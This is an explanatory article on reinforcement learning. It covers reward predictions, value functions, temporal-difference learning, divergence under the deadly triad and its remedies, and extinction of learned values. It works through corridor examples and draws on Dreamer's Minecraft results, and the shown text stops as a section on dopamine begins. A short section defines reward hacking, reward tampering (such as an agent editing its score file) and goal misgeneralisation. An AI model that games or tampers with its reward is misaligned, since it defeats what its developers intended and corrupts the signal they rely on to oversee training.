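# Learned reward predictions: how they guide behaviour when no reward arrives, and what can go wrong in reward-based training

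## What is a learned reward prediction, and how does it guide action?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. In many tasks reward is rare, so most reinforcement learning methods also learn to predict how much reward lies ahead. This learned reward prediction guides the agent or its training when no reward arrives.

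To obtain a diamond in the video game Minecraft, a player has to gather wood, make tools, dig for stone and iron, and make better tools from those, which takes an experienced human about 20 minutes. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes Dreamer, a program that learned to do this from scratch, without recordings of human play. Each attempt, or episode, lasts until the player dies or for at most 36,000 steps (30 minutes), and the program must work through a sequence of 12 items that ends with the diamond. Almost every step earns no reward. Walking towards a cave and digging through bare rock both earn zero, but an agent that did neither would never reach the iron or the diamond.

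All ten of Dreamer's training runs found at least one diamond, but the preprint of the same work, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), reports a success rate of 0.4% of episodes by the end of the 100-million-step training budget.

### The basic quantities

At each step, the agent is in a state, which consists of the parts of its situation that matter for what comes next, and it takes an action. The policy, written π, is the rule or network that chooses the action. The reward, r, is the number that the training process assigns to what the agent has just done. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls it an "immediate evaluation".

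What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards from now on, with later ones usually counted for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length survey of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent has a mild reason to reach the reward sooner. As a rule of thumb, the agent looks ahead about 1/(1 − γ) steps.

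A discounted reward prediction depends on how far away a reward is as well as how large it is. Dreamer uses a discount factor of γ = 0.997, which gives it a horizon of about 333 steps, or about 17 seconds of Minecraft. A reward 1,000 steps away still counts for 5% of its full value, but a diamond 20 minutes away counts for less than 10⁻³¹ of its value, which is effectively nothing. Dreamer can still reach the diamond because it also gets rewards for earlier items, so each prediction only has to reach as far as the next few items.

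A value function is a prediction of the return. It comes in two forms:

V(s) = the average return from state s, if the agent follows π from there on

Q(s, a) = the average return from state s, if the agent first takes action a and follows π after that

The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than what the policy does on average in that state. It is negative for actions that are worse than average, and it averages to zero over the actions the policy chooses.

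The same survey has an example small enough to work by hand. A corridor has five squares in a column, and the agent can move up or down. Both end squares end the episode. Entering the bottom one pays 1, and every other move pays 0. Call the three squares in between s₁, s₂ and s₃, from top to bottom. These are the Q values for an agent that plays perfectly after its first move:

| State and move | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 |
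|---|---|---|---|
| s₁, up (a dead end) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s₁, down | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| s₂, up | 0 | 0.729 | 1 |
| s₂, down | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| s₃, up | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| s₃, down | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Neither move from s₂ earns an immediate reward, but at γ = 0.9 the agent moves down because the predicted return is 0.9 for that move and 0.729 for the other. At γ = 0, the agent considers only the immediate reward, so it has no preference in s₂. It also has no preference there at γ = 1, because a detour through s₁ doesn't reduce the return.

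The correct value of a state also depends on the policy, even when the corridor and its rewards stay the same. For perfect play at γ = 0.9, V(s₂) is 0.9. For a policy that tosses a coin at every step, V(s₂) is only about 0.38, because the agent moves the wrong way half the time and sometimes falls off the top. Under that policy, going down from s₂ has a Q of about 0.60 and going up about 0.15, which gives advantages of roughly +0.22 and −0.22.

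These numbers come from exact arithmetic on a known corridor. A real agent has to learn such predictions from experience, often by temporal-difference learning. This method moves each prediction towards the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the next state.

### Reward, value function and reward model

Much confusion in this subject comes from using "reward" for three different numbers. In a game, the reward is usually set by a fixed rule, such as one that gives a reward for collecting an item but not for taking a step. No such rule exists for training a language model to give answers that people prefer, so developers collect human judgements, train a network called the reward model to imitate them, and use its output as the reward. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

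Reward models and value functions predict different things, but people mix them up because both are learned predictors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) summarizes the reward model as "How good is this whole answer?" and the value function as "How much reward remains from here?" The reward model scores answers in place of a judge, and the value function predicts how much reward the judge or the reward model will give to an answer that is still unfinished.

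| | What the number measures | Where it comes from | If the policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | The worth of what the agent has just done | The environment, a programmed rule or a judge | The same act still earns the same reward |
| Value function | The reward still to come | Learned from what follows when a given policy acts | Old predictions go out of date |
| Reward model | The score a judge would give | Learned from the judge's past scores or comparisons | The same answer still gets the same score |

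The last column is the most useful test. In the corridor, switching from coin-tossing to perfect play more than doubled V(s₂), although every reward stayed the same. The textbook makes the same distinction for language models, where developers usually compute the targets for a value function from the current policy's own output. Those targets change as the policy changes, whereas labels for correct and incorrect answers stay fixed.

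Some reward models, called outcome reward models, estimate at every word of an answer the probability that the answer will turn out correct. With γ = 1 and a single reward at the end, they closely resemble value functions and can share the same network design, but their training targets come from a different source. Dreamer also uses a network that predicts the reward of a single imagined step. This network is a learned copy of the game's reward rule and does not predict rewards beyond that step.

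### From prediction to action

A prediction does nothing by itself. Some procedure has to turn it into behaviour, and there are three common ones.

The most direct way to choose an action from learned reward predictions is to compare the Q values of the available actions and take the highest. Greydanus and Olah (2019) point out in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* that this is the obvious reason to learn Q at all, since V scores states and does not by itself rank the actions that lead out of them. During training, the agent usually makes occasional exceptions, such as taking a random action one time in ten, to gather evidence about actions it currently rates low. The method suits a short list of actions, but for a robot arm that can apply any force within a range, finding the highest Q is itself a hard search problem.

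The second route is planning. If the agent has a model of how the world responds, it can try out moves in the model, stop after some number of steps n, and let V stand in for everything after that:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ)

From s₂ in the corridor, one step of lookahead gives 0.9 × V(s₃) = 0.9 for down and 0.9 × V(s₁) = 0.729 for up, the same as the Q values. Chess players do something similar when they read a few moves ahead and then judge the position by intuition. Hafner and colleagues cite MuZero as a learning program that plans with a value prediction model. This kind of planning also uses the prediction when choosing an action, but only at the end points of the search, so a deeper search depends less on the prediction and more on the model.

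In the third route, actor-critic training, the prediction guides action indirectly. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a value function, often a second network, as in the algorithms that *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) compares. After the actor takes an action, training compares an estimate of the resulting return with the critic's prediction for the state in which the action was taken. Training makes the action more likely if the estimate is higher than the prediction, which is called a positive advantage, and less likely if it is lower. Without the critic, the actor would have to learn from raw returns, which vary so much by luck that learning can be very slow.

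Dreamer shows how much an actor can depend on its critic. It trains its actor on imagined runs of 16 steps inside a learned model of the game. In Minecraft, 16 steps last less than a second, so hardly any run will contain a reward. When a run has no reward, the actor can learn which moves are worth making only from the critic's predictions along the run and at its end.

Yet when Dreamer plays, it samples each action from the actor, with no lookahead, so deleting the critic from the finished agent would not change its play. This is normal for actor-critic systems. A finished actor follows a policy that reward predictions helped to train, but it does not use those predictions when it acts. Correcting an error in the critic after training would therefore not change the actor's behaviour, whereas correcting a Q value could change the next move of a Q-based agent, which acts on its reward predictions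 directly.

### Two meanings of "no current reward"

"No reward arrives" can mean that a step gives zero reward but reward can still come later in the episode. Digging through rock is one example, as is either move from s₂. The agent can still use its predictions through any of the three routes, and because the reward eventually arrives or fails to arrive, the agent gets evidence against a bad prediction.

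Designers can also put something into the gap. One option is an exploration bonus, an extra internal reward for actions that the agent has seldom tried. Another is reward shaping, extra reward for states that look like progress. Shaping has a known danger, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning* illustrates with a football-playing agent: paid for making contact with the ball, it might learn to touch the ball over and over and never try to win. One form of shaping avoids this. Choose any fixed score Φ for states, and add to each reward the bonus

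γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Over an episode, the intermediate terms in the discounted bonuses cancel. If Φ is zero where the episode ends, only −Φ(starting state) remains. This is the same whatever the agent does, so the best policy is still the best. *Reinforcement Learning* also reports a proof that, when the agent keeps a separate value for each state, adding this bonus is equivalent to starting with V(s) = Φ(s), so the bonus is in effect a prediction that a person wrote in advance.

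The other meaning is a deployment with no reward signal at all. A chat model receives no reward after each sentence it writes for a user, and a warehouse robot may have no device that could compute one. Supplying reward in the real world is hard enough that some researchers avoid it even in training. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, a later system that, partly for this reason, learned the diamond task entirely from a fixed set of recorded experience. The task takes human players about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and in tests a fixed sequence of prompts guides Dreamer 4 from one sub-task to the next.

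An agent deployed without a reward signal can still use what it learned in training to choose actions. Its policy maps states to actions without needing reward as an input. Stored Q values can still be used to rank actions, and a planner can use a stored V to score end points. A developer can also have a language model draft several answers and show the user only the one that a reward model scores highest. But if the weights are frozen, mistaken predictions are not corrected, and the agent will keep acting on them.

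Either of the two meanings can apply without the other, even in a single system. An agent can go long stretches without reward in training, then regularly encounter reward-like events in deployment, such as diamonds or praise from users, that no longer train it.

### Wrong rewards and wrong predictions

Three terms for failure recur in this literature. Reward hacking is getting high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, as the ball-touching footballer does. Reward tampering is a form of reward hacking in which the agent changes the reward signal or the process that computes it, for example by editing the file that holds its score. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues something other than what training rewarded.

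All of these differ from a wrong prediction, as the corridor shows. If the designer puts the reward of 1 at the top by mistake, the agent learns accurate values and walks to the wrong end. More training makes it better at reaching that end, because nothing in its experience contradicts what it has learned. The error is in the reward, and only someone who knows what the corridor was for can detect it.

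Now suppose the reward is in the right place but the agent predicts V(s₁) = 2, when the true value is 0.81. From s₂, going up now scores 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 against 0.9 for going down, so the agent goes up. At s₁ it finds no reward, and no onward move that justifies a value of 2. If it is still learning, the prediction falls, and after enough visits the agent starts going down from s₂ instead. The reward itself can thus correct a wrong prediction, as long as the agent keeps visiting the state, the reward keeps arriving, and the agent keeps learning from it.

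Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when neither error is present in training. An agent that has only seen corridors with the exit at the bottom may have learned to reach the exit or just to go down. In those corridors, both policies earn the same return and have the same correct values. The policies lead to different behaviour only in a corridor with the exit at the top. If there is no reward signal there, an agent that learned to go down will keep going down.

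## How does temporal-difference learning produce the predictions?

A value function predicts the return, but an agent doesn't see the whole return until the episode is over. Temporal-difference (TD) learning corrects each prediction before then by comparing it with the next one. Sutton's *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988) illustrates this with a forecaster who estimates every day how likely it is to rain on Saturday. If the estimate is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, the forecaster can raise the estimate for days like Monday without waiting for Saturday. Tuesday's estimate may be wrong too, but it draws on one more day of observations.

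The simplest version for predicting returns is TD(0). Suppose the agent leaves state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. The update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The term in brackets is the TD error, δ (delta), which is the reward received plus the discounted next prediction, minus the previous prediction. The first two terms, r + γV(s′), form the target. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the previous prediction moves towards the target, so with α = 0.5 it moves halfway. Training a prediction towards a target that itself contains a prediction is called bootstrapping, and it is the source of most of TD learning's strengths and problems.

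### A corridor, pass by pass

Suppose a one-way corridor A → B → C → end gives a reward of 1 on leaving C and no other reward. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, with every prediction starting at 0. The end has value 0 because no reward follows it.

| Pass | δ leaving A | δ leaving B | δ leaving C | V(A) after | V(B) after | V(C) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
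| 3 | 0.203 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.304 | 0.338 | 0.125 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first pass, only the last step changes a prediction. On the second pass, the step from B to C still gives no reward, but it now leads to a state with a predicted return of 0.5. The TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and V(B) rises to 0.225. On the third pass, V(A) rises in the same way. The reward still comes only at the end of the corridor, but its effect on the predictions spreads back one state per pass.

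An actor can learn from the same errors, as Barto explains in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia* (1995). Suppose B also had a door to an empty room with value 0. After the second pass, stepping through the door gives a TD error of 0 − 0.225 = −0.225, while stepping to C gives 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.225 = 0.45. Neither step earns a reward, but the errors immediately train the actor to prefer C. Barto calls the critic's signal to the actor "effective reinforcement" and notes that the critic's behaviour closely resembles that of dopamine neurons.

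A rise in value causes learning only if it is unexpected, and a fully predicted reward causes no further learning. Once the predictions have settled, the value still rises from 0.9 at B to 1 at C, but the TD error on that step is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, because discounting accounts for the whole rise.

### From checkers to a general method

The earliest well-known program to learn this way was Arthur Samuel's checkers player of 1959. It used the difference between its evaluations of successive positions to correct the earlier evaluation. Similar rules appeared over the next decades as parts of larger systems, including a pole-balancing program that Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson published in 1983. These rules worked, but nobody had proved that they would arrive at correct predictions. Ian Witten had sketched a proof in 1977, but Sutton concluded that the theorem was probably false.

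Sutton's 1988 paper studied the learning rule apart from these systems, as a way to predict any outcome, not only reward. It also gave the first convergence proof, for a simple class of problems. In 1989, Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning, the version of TD learning that predicts action values. By 1992, Gerald Tesauro had used TD learning to train TD-Gammon, a strong backgammon program.

### What is gained by not waiting

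Monte Carlo learning instead waits until the episode ends, then moves each prediction towards the return that followed. In the corridor it does better than TD(0). With the same step size, the values after one pass are (0.405, 0.45, 0.5), so even A's prediction has improved. But the corridor is the best possible case for waiting, because there is only one path and the return doesn't vary by chance.

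Monte Carlo and TD learning respond differently to a lucky win. Sutton describes a board-game position known from long experience to be bad, with nine losses for every win. A player reaches a new position, moves from it into the bad one, and then happens to win. Monte Carlo learning would score the new position as a win, because that is the only outcome that has ever followed it, while TD learning would score it as bad, because it led to a position that usually leads to a loss. The earlier games provide far more evidence about the bad position than this one result does.

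Sutton measured the difference in a small experiment in the same paper. Each walk starts in the middle of five squares in a row and moves left or right with equal probability until it leaves the row at one end. The task is to predict, from each square, the probability that the walk will leave on the right. The correct answers range from 1/6 to 5/6. Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and presented each set repeatedly until the predictions stopped changing. TD(0) gave the smallest average error, and learning from final outcomes gave the largest.

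TD(0) does better on new walks because it learns the predictions that would be exactly right if moves between squares always occurred with the frequencies seen in the ten training walks. Learning from outcomes fits the training outcomes as closely as possible, but ten walks are a small and lopsided sample, so its predictions carry over less well. *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* explains the same advantage through crossing paths. When two episodes pass through the same state, Monte Carlo learning updates the earlier states of each episode using only that episode's ending, whereas TD learning in effect averages both endings for the earlier states of both episodes.

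This works only if the state contains what matters for the future. Sutton also gives a counterexample, in which the bad position usually loses but always wins when the player has come from the new one. TD learning then passes the wrong evaluation back to the new position, whereas Monte Carlo learning gets it right. A network may also treat two states as similar when a wall separates them. *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* shows that both methods make errors in that case, but that TD learning amplifies them because each wrong prediction becomes part of the target for others.

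### Multi-step targets and TD(λ)

The target can use any number of steps from one to the whole episode. An n-step target has the same form as the planning sum in the previous section, except that its n rewards come from real experience instead of a model. With n = 2, the first pass through the corridor already raises V(B) to 0.45, because the reward is within two steps of B, while V(A) stays at 0. With a larger n, earlier states learn about a reward in fewer episodes, and the target relies less on predictions that may be wrong, but it also includes more of the randomness in each episode.

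TD(λ), where λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1, blends all these lengths. It follows from a piece of algebra. If P₁, P₂, …, Pₘ are successive predictions of a final outcome z, with no discounting, then

z − Pₜ = (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) + (Pₜ₊₂ − Pₜ₊₁) + … + (z − Pₘ)

The error in a prediction is thus the sum of all the later changes in prediction. Each time the prediction changes, a program can correct all the earlier predictions by the same amount, so it can learn from final outcomes without storing the episode. Sutton proved that for linear predictions this procedure, TD(1), makes the same total changes as learning from the outcome at the end of the episode. TD(λ) shrinks the correction by a factor of λ for each step back in time, or by γλ when there is discounting. Each earlier state has an eligibility trace, a running record of how much of the correction still applies to it.

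These are the values after the first pass through the corridor:

| λ | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.101 | 0.225 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

The top row is TD(0) and the bottom row matches Monte Carlo learning. When Sutton presented each set of random walks only once, error was lowest at a λ of about 0.3. TD(0) had higher error because it spreads reward information back only one state per pass, and λ = 1 was still the worst setting. Language-model training often uses the same weighting to estimate advantages, a method called generalised advantage estimation.

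### Learning action values

The same idea works for Q. After the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, Q-learning makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

where the maximum runs over the actions b available in s′. A close relative, Sarsa, replaces the maximum with the Q value of the action that the agent actually takes next.

Sarsa and Q-learning learn different values when the agent doesn't behave as well as it could. In the five-square corridor of the previous section, an agent that tosses a coin at every step has a true Q of about 0.60 for moving down from s₂, and Sarsa would learn that number. Q-learning would learn 0.9, the value under perfect play, from the same experience. Learning about one policy from data that another policy produced is called off-policy learning. Learning is on-policy when the two policies are the same. Off-policy learning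 lets an agent explore, or reuse old recordings, while it learns the values of a better policy. However, the maximum in Q-learning tends to pick out predictions that are too high by chance.

### What the TD error measures in a deep network

In a table, the TD error has a second meaning. On the first pass through the corridor, the error at C was 1 and V(C) rose by 0.5. Divide the rise by the step size and the result is the TD error again. Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, separate the two readings:

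explicit TD error = target − prediction

implicit TD error = (prediction after the update − prediction before it) / α

The implicit and explicit errors are always equal in a table, but they can differ when the prediction is computed from features. Suppose the prediction is w times x, where x is a feature of the state and w is a weight that the agent learns. The update changes w by αδx, which changes the prediction by αδx², so the implicit error is x² times the explicit one. For x = 2, the prediction moves four times as far as it would in a table. Training on many examples at once increases the difference, because an update for one example also shifts the predictions for the others.

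Rojas and Lee measured the gap while training agents on a pendulum task and on the Atari game Breakout. It was larger for the larger, more nonlinear networks and shrank as learning settled. The gap matters most for algorithms that reuse the TD error for another purpose, such as those that keep a running estimate of the average reward per step and adjust it by the TD error. In Breakout, this estimate could diverge when adjusted by the explicit error and was much steadier with the implicit error. In two other comparisons, the explicit version was stable, but the implicit error gave better scores, though only slightly better for the actor-critic algorithm A2C.

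Each of these comparisons used one environment, with four runs per setting for the average-reward estimates and eight for the scores, so the size of the benefit in other environments is uncertain. Rojas and Lee's history is also debatable. They trace the implicit reading to Sutton's phrase "temporally successive predictions", but the weather example compares Monday's forecast with Tuesday's, not Monday's forecast before and after a correction. The algebra is sound whether or not they are right about the history. In a deep network, the TD error is the gap that the update is meant to close, and the prediction may change by a quite different amount.

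### When the predictions converge

Sutton's 1988 theorem covers TD(0) with linear predictions, in problems where every episode ends. If no state's feature vector is a weighted sum of the other states' feature vectors, and the step size is small enough, the predictions converge on average to the correct ones. Later proofs established more, but proofs in this area are easy to get wrong. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) cites a 2012 paper on off-policy actor-critic learning whose erratum indicates that one of its major results was entirely wrong.

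Zhang therefore wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They establish that Q-learning with a table converges to the values of the best policy, and that TD with linear predictions converges to a fixed answer, in both cases with probability 1. The main conditions are these:

- The number of states and actions is finite, and γ is below 1.
- The agent follows one fixed policy that can get from any state to any other (for Q-learning, from any state and action to any other) and doesn't lock it into a regular cycle.
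- For linear TD, no feature is redundant.
- The step size at time t is 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1.

The lower limit of 2/3 comes from the method of proof, and other proofs allow other rates. When outcomes are random, the step size must shrink, because a constant one would keep the predictions fluctuating with each unexpected outcome. A constant step size of 0.5 worked in the corridor because nothing there was random.

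If the features can't express the true values, linear TD converges to an approximation of them. The proof that it converges assumes that the data come from the policy whose values the agent is learning. Most deep agents that use Q-learning neither store their values in a table nor learn only from that policy's data.

### How predictions can grow without any reward

A table needs a separate entry for every state, which is impractical in a game with millions of screens. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula or network with far fewer adjustable numbers than states. Changing the prediction for one state then changes it for others, possibly including the state whose prediction is used to compute the target.

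*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) illustrates a possible consequence of this with a two-state example from John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy. State s₁ leads to s₂, and in a simplified version s₂ leads only back to itself. There is no reward, so both true values are 0. The agent has a single weight w and predicts w for s₁ and 2w for s₂, so both predictions would be correct if w were 0.

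Now suppose the agent updates only s₁. The TD error is 0 + γ × 2w − w = (2γ − 1)w, so each update gives

w ← w[1 + α(2γ − 1)]

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, each update multiplies w by 1.08, so after 100 updates the predicted reward is about 2,200 times its initial size. The prediction for s₁ moves towards a target of 1.8w, but raising w raises the target by almost twice as much, so the prediction never reaches it. In the previous section, an inflated prediction came down once the agent kept visiting the state and finding no reward, but here the prediction keeps growing even though the agent finds no reward on any visit.

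In this example, the divergence requires a shared weight, bootstrapping and off-policy data together, and removing any one of them stops it. With a table in place of the shared weight, V(s₁) would move towards 0.9 × V(s₂) and stay there, which might be wrong but would be bounded. With Monte Carlo targets in place of bootstrapping, the target would be the actual return of 0, and w would shrink by 10% per update. With on-policy data, the agent would spend nearly all its time in s₂, where each update multiplies w by 1 − 4α(1 − γ) = 0.96. If s₁ and s₂ were updated equally often, w would still grow, since 1.08 × 0.96 is about 1.04, but two updates of s₂ for each update of s₁ are just enough to shrink it.

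In their 2018 textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the "deadly triad". *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) works through the two states with γ = 0.99 and 99% of the updates in the first one. It describes w = 0 as a repelling equilibrium, where an agent that starts exactly there stays there, but even a tiny error grows.

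The problem predates deep learning. In 1995, Leemon Baird built an example in which Q-learning with linear predictions diverges, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that it involves no deep network. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the triad to explain why TD-Gammon succeeded while Q-learning diverges in Baird's example. TD-Gammon bootstrapped and used a network, but it learned from games played by the same policy it was evaluating. The survey adds that any two of the three ingredients are safe together. That claim is too strong for neural networks, since *Learning to Play* (2026) points to an example in which on-policy training also diverges.

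### How often it happens in deep agents

The deep Q-network (DQN), the program that learned to play many Atari games in the 2010s, combines all three ingredients. It uses a neural network, bootstraps, and trains on stored experience that older versions of its policy produced, yet it learned well. To find out why, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings and three repeats of each.

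They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and used γ = 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Any prediction beyond 100 in size therefore had to be wrong, and they called this soft divergence. No run diverged without limit. Soft divergence, however, was common:

| Variant | Share of runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, all settings | 61% |
| Q-learning, one-step targets | 94% |
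| Q-learning, ten-step targets | 21% |
| Q-learning, small networks | 53% |
| Q-learning, larger networks | 67% |
| Double Q-learning, all network sizes | about 10% |

Double Q-learning, in the form tested here, combines a correction for overestimation with targets from a separate, slowly changing copy of the network. Some settings were deliberately extreme, so 61% is not the failure rate of a well-tuned agent. The differences between rows are more informative. Failures were less common with less bootstrapping, as the theory predicts. Larger networks failed more often, although van Hasselt and colleagues had expected the opposite because they thought a big network should behave more like a lookup table.

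Predictions often rose past a million and then fell back below 100. The two-state example can behave like this too if the agent also learns a second number u and predicts w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). The values then grow very large before settling at zero. Runs with soft divergence tended to score badly in the games, but some runs with values around 1,000 played reasonably well. An agent that picks the action with the highest Q can choose well even when the values are the wrong size, as long as they rank the actions correctly, and in those runs the ranking was still roughly right.

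More recent evidence comes from *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, in which Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated two-legged walker with soft actor-critic, a widely used off-policy algorithm. They made the networks unusually wide, with 2,048 units per layer, and trained them four times on each step of experience. An automatic guard stopped a run when the critic's training error or its predictions exploded. Within 80,000 steps, it had stopped 31 of the 64 runs, which differed only in their random seeds.

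With networks of the standard 256 units, the guard stopped none of 24 runs within 40,000 steps, even at 16 updates per step. It stopped all ten wide-network runs at that rate. The wide networks also trained on larger batches, so width alone may not be the cause. Still, both studies suggest that larger critics are more likely to diverge unless the designer adds something to prevent it.

### What designers do about it

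The standard remedy is a target network, a second copy of the agent's value network. The agent computes targets from this copy and refreshes it only occasionally. In the two-state example, 100 updates multiply w by 1.8 with a frozen copy, compared with 2,200 without one. After the copy is refreshed, w grows by another factor of 1.8. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that a target network slows the divergence but doesn't remove its cause.

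According to *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026), one earlier guarantee for linear Q-learning with target networks required extra constraints on the weights, which changed the method's solution. The paper analyses when refreshing the target network periodically or gradually can stabilise the method without those constraints. *Deep Q-Learning with Gradient Target Tracking* (2025) replaces the periodic refresh with continuous tracking, so the designer no longer has to tune how often to copy the weights.

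Another group of methods changes the network itself. Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside each layer, which limits how far a change in the weights can inflate the output. According to *Priors Matter* (2025), Matteo Gallici and colleagues showed that it stabilises deep Q-learning both in theory and in practice. *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025) builds on CrossQ, a method that drops the target network and uses batch normalisation, which rescales signals across a batch of examples.

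A critic whose predictions stay in bounds can still train a poor actor. When Bu and colleagues added layer normalisation to the wide critics, the guard stopped none of 32 runs, compared with 17 of 32 without it. But in the 15 pairs where neither run was stopped, the median final return was 85 with normalisation and 252 without it. These runs were short, and the result comes from one task.

Gradient TD methods address a cause of the divergence: ordinary TD adjusts the prediction as if the target were fixed, although both depend on the same weights. In the two-state example, the TD error is 0.8w, so reducing w makes the error smaller. In 1995, Baird proposed doing this by following the full slope of the squared error. With α = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1 − 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.936, and w goes to zero. In larger problems, however, this approach can settle on different values from those TD is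 meant to find. Gradient TD methods, introduced in 2008, keep the convergence guarantee and are designed to find the usual TD values.

Designers have rarely used gradient TD methods in deep agents, partly because the versions that work with neural networks used only one-step targets and so learned slowly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces*, Elelimy, Daley and colleagues (2025) extend these methods to TD(λ)-style targets, both for agents that store past experience and for agents that learn from each step once and discard it. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that one gradient TD method converges with eligibility traces and off-policy data, without the fixed limits on the weights that earlier proofs required.

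A designer can also watch for divergence and stop the affected runs early. Bu and colleagues found that the rate of growth in the predictions by step 15,000 gave a useful ranking of which runs the guard would stop soonest. At that step, the predictions in those runs were typically still less than a hundredth of the level at which the guard acted. Ending the runs with the fastest growth early saved about 10% of the computing time on the walker. For TD3, another off-policy algorithm, the same ranking was no better than chance.

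## What do animals and machines do when the reward changes or stops?

In the one-way corridor A → B → C → end, TD learning settled on predictions of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Suppose the reward at the end now disappears for good, and the agent keeps learning with the same settings (γ = 0.9, α = 0.5). The correct values are all 0 from that moment, but the predictions take several trips to come down:

| Trips without reward | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
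|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.675 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.709 | 0.45 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.557 | 0.281 | 0.063 |

On the first trip, only the last step produces a TD error. The steps out of A and B produce none because the old predictions for successive states still agree. V(A) therefore stays at 0.81 for the first two trips, then falls to 0.709 on the third and 0.557 on the fourth.

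The delay matters if the agent has something better to do. Suppose that before each trip it can choose a fallback worth 0.6 instead. V(A) drops below 0.6 only after the fourth trip, so the agent wastes four trips. With a step size of 0.1, which works better when rewards vary by chance, it would waste 18. With Monte Carlo learning and α = 0.5, it would waste only one, because the return of 0 halves V(A) directly. Relying on earlier experience helps TD(0) as long as that experience still applies, but here the reward has stopped.

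Once the agent gives up, it stops visiting A and gets no new evidence about it, so V(A) stays at 0.557. If the fallback later drops to 0.5, the agent will start walking the corridor again. If the reward comes back, the agent won't detect it unless it sometimes explores.

### Stored values and planned values

A stored value includes no record of the reward it came from, so A's value of 0.81 isn't linked to the reward after C. If the agent finds that C no longer leads to a reward, its value for A stays the same until the updates have passed back from C to A.

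A planning agent instead stores the fact that A leads to B and B to C, along with the reward for each step. When it finds that leaving C now gives a reward of 0, it recomputes the value of A as 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 0 = 0 and takes the fallback next time. It wastes one trip, or none if an experimenter first places it at C. However, it needs more computation at every decision. A planner that reduces computation by looking only one step ahead and then relying on the stored V(B) would still waste three trips.

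The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, lies in between. For each state, the agent stores how many times it can expect to visit every state from there on, with later visits discounted. From A, these numbers are 1 for A itself, 0.9 for B and 0.81 for C. Multiplying each by the reward for leaving that state and adding up gives

V(A) = 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81

A successor representation adjusts quickly to a change in the rewards but slowly to a change in the route. If the agent resets its stored value for the last reward to 0, V(A) becomes 0 at once, with no search. If the reward stays where it is but a new wall diverts the agent from B straight to the end, the expected visits are wrong and the agent has to relearn them by TD updates. The expected visits to C from A stay at 0.81 after the first trip, then fall to 0.608 after the second and 0.405 after the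 third, so the agent wastes three trips where a full planner would waste one.

### Dopamine and the missing juice

Some neurons in the midbrain release dopamine, a chemical messenger, in areas involved in motivation and action. In the 1980s and 1990s, Wolfram Schultz's group recorded from such neurons in monkeys learning to touch a lever for a drop of juice when a small light came on. Schultz, Dayan and Montague matched these recordings to the TD error in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997).

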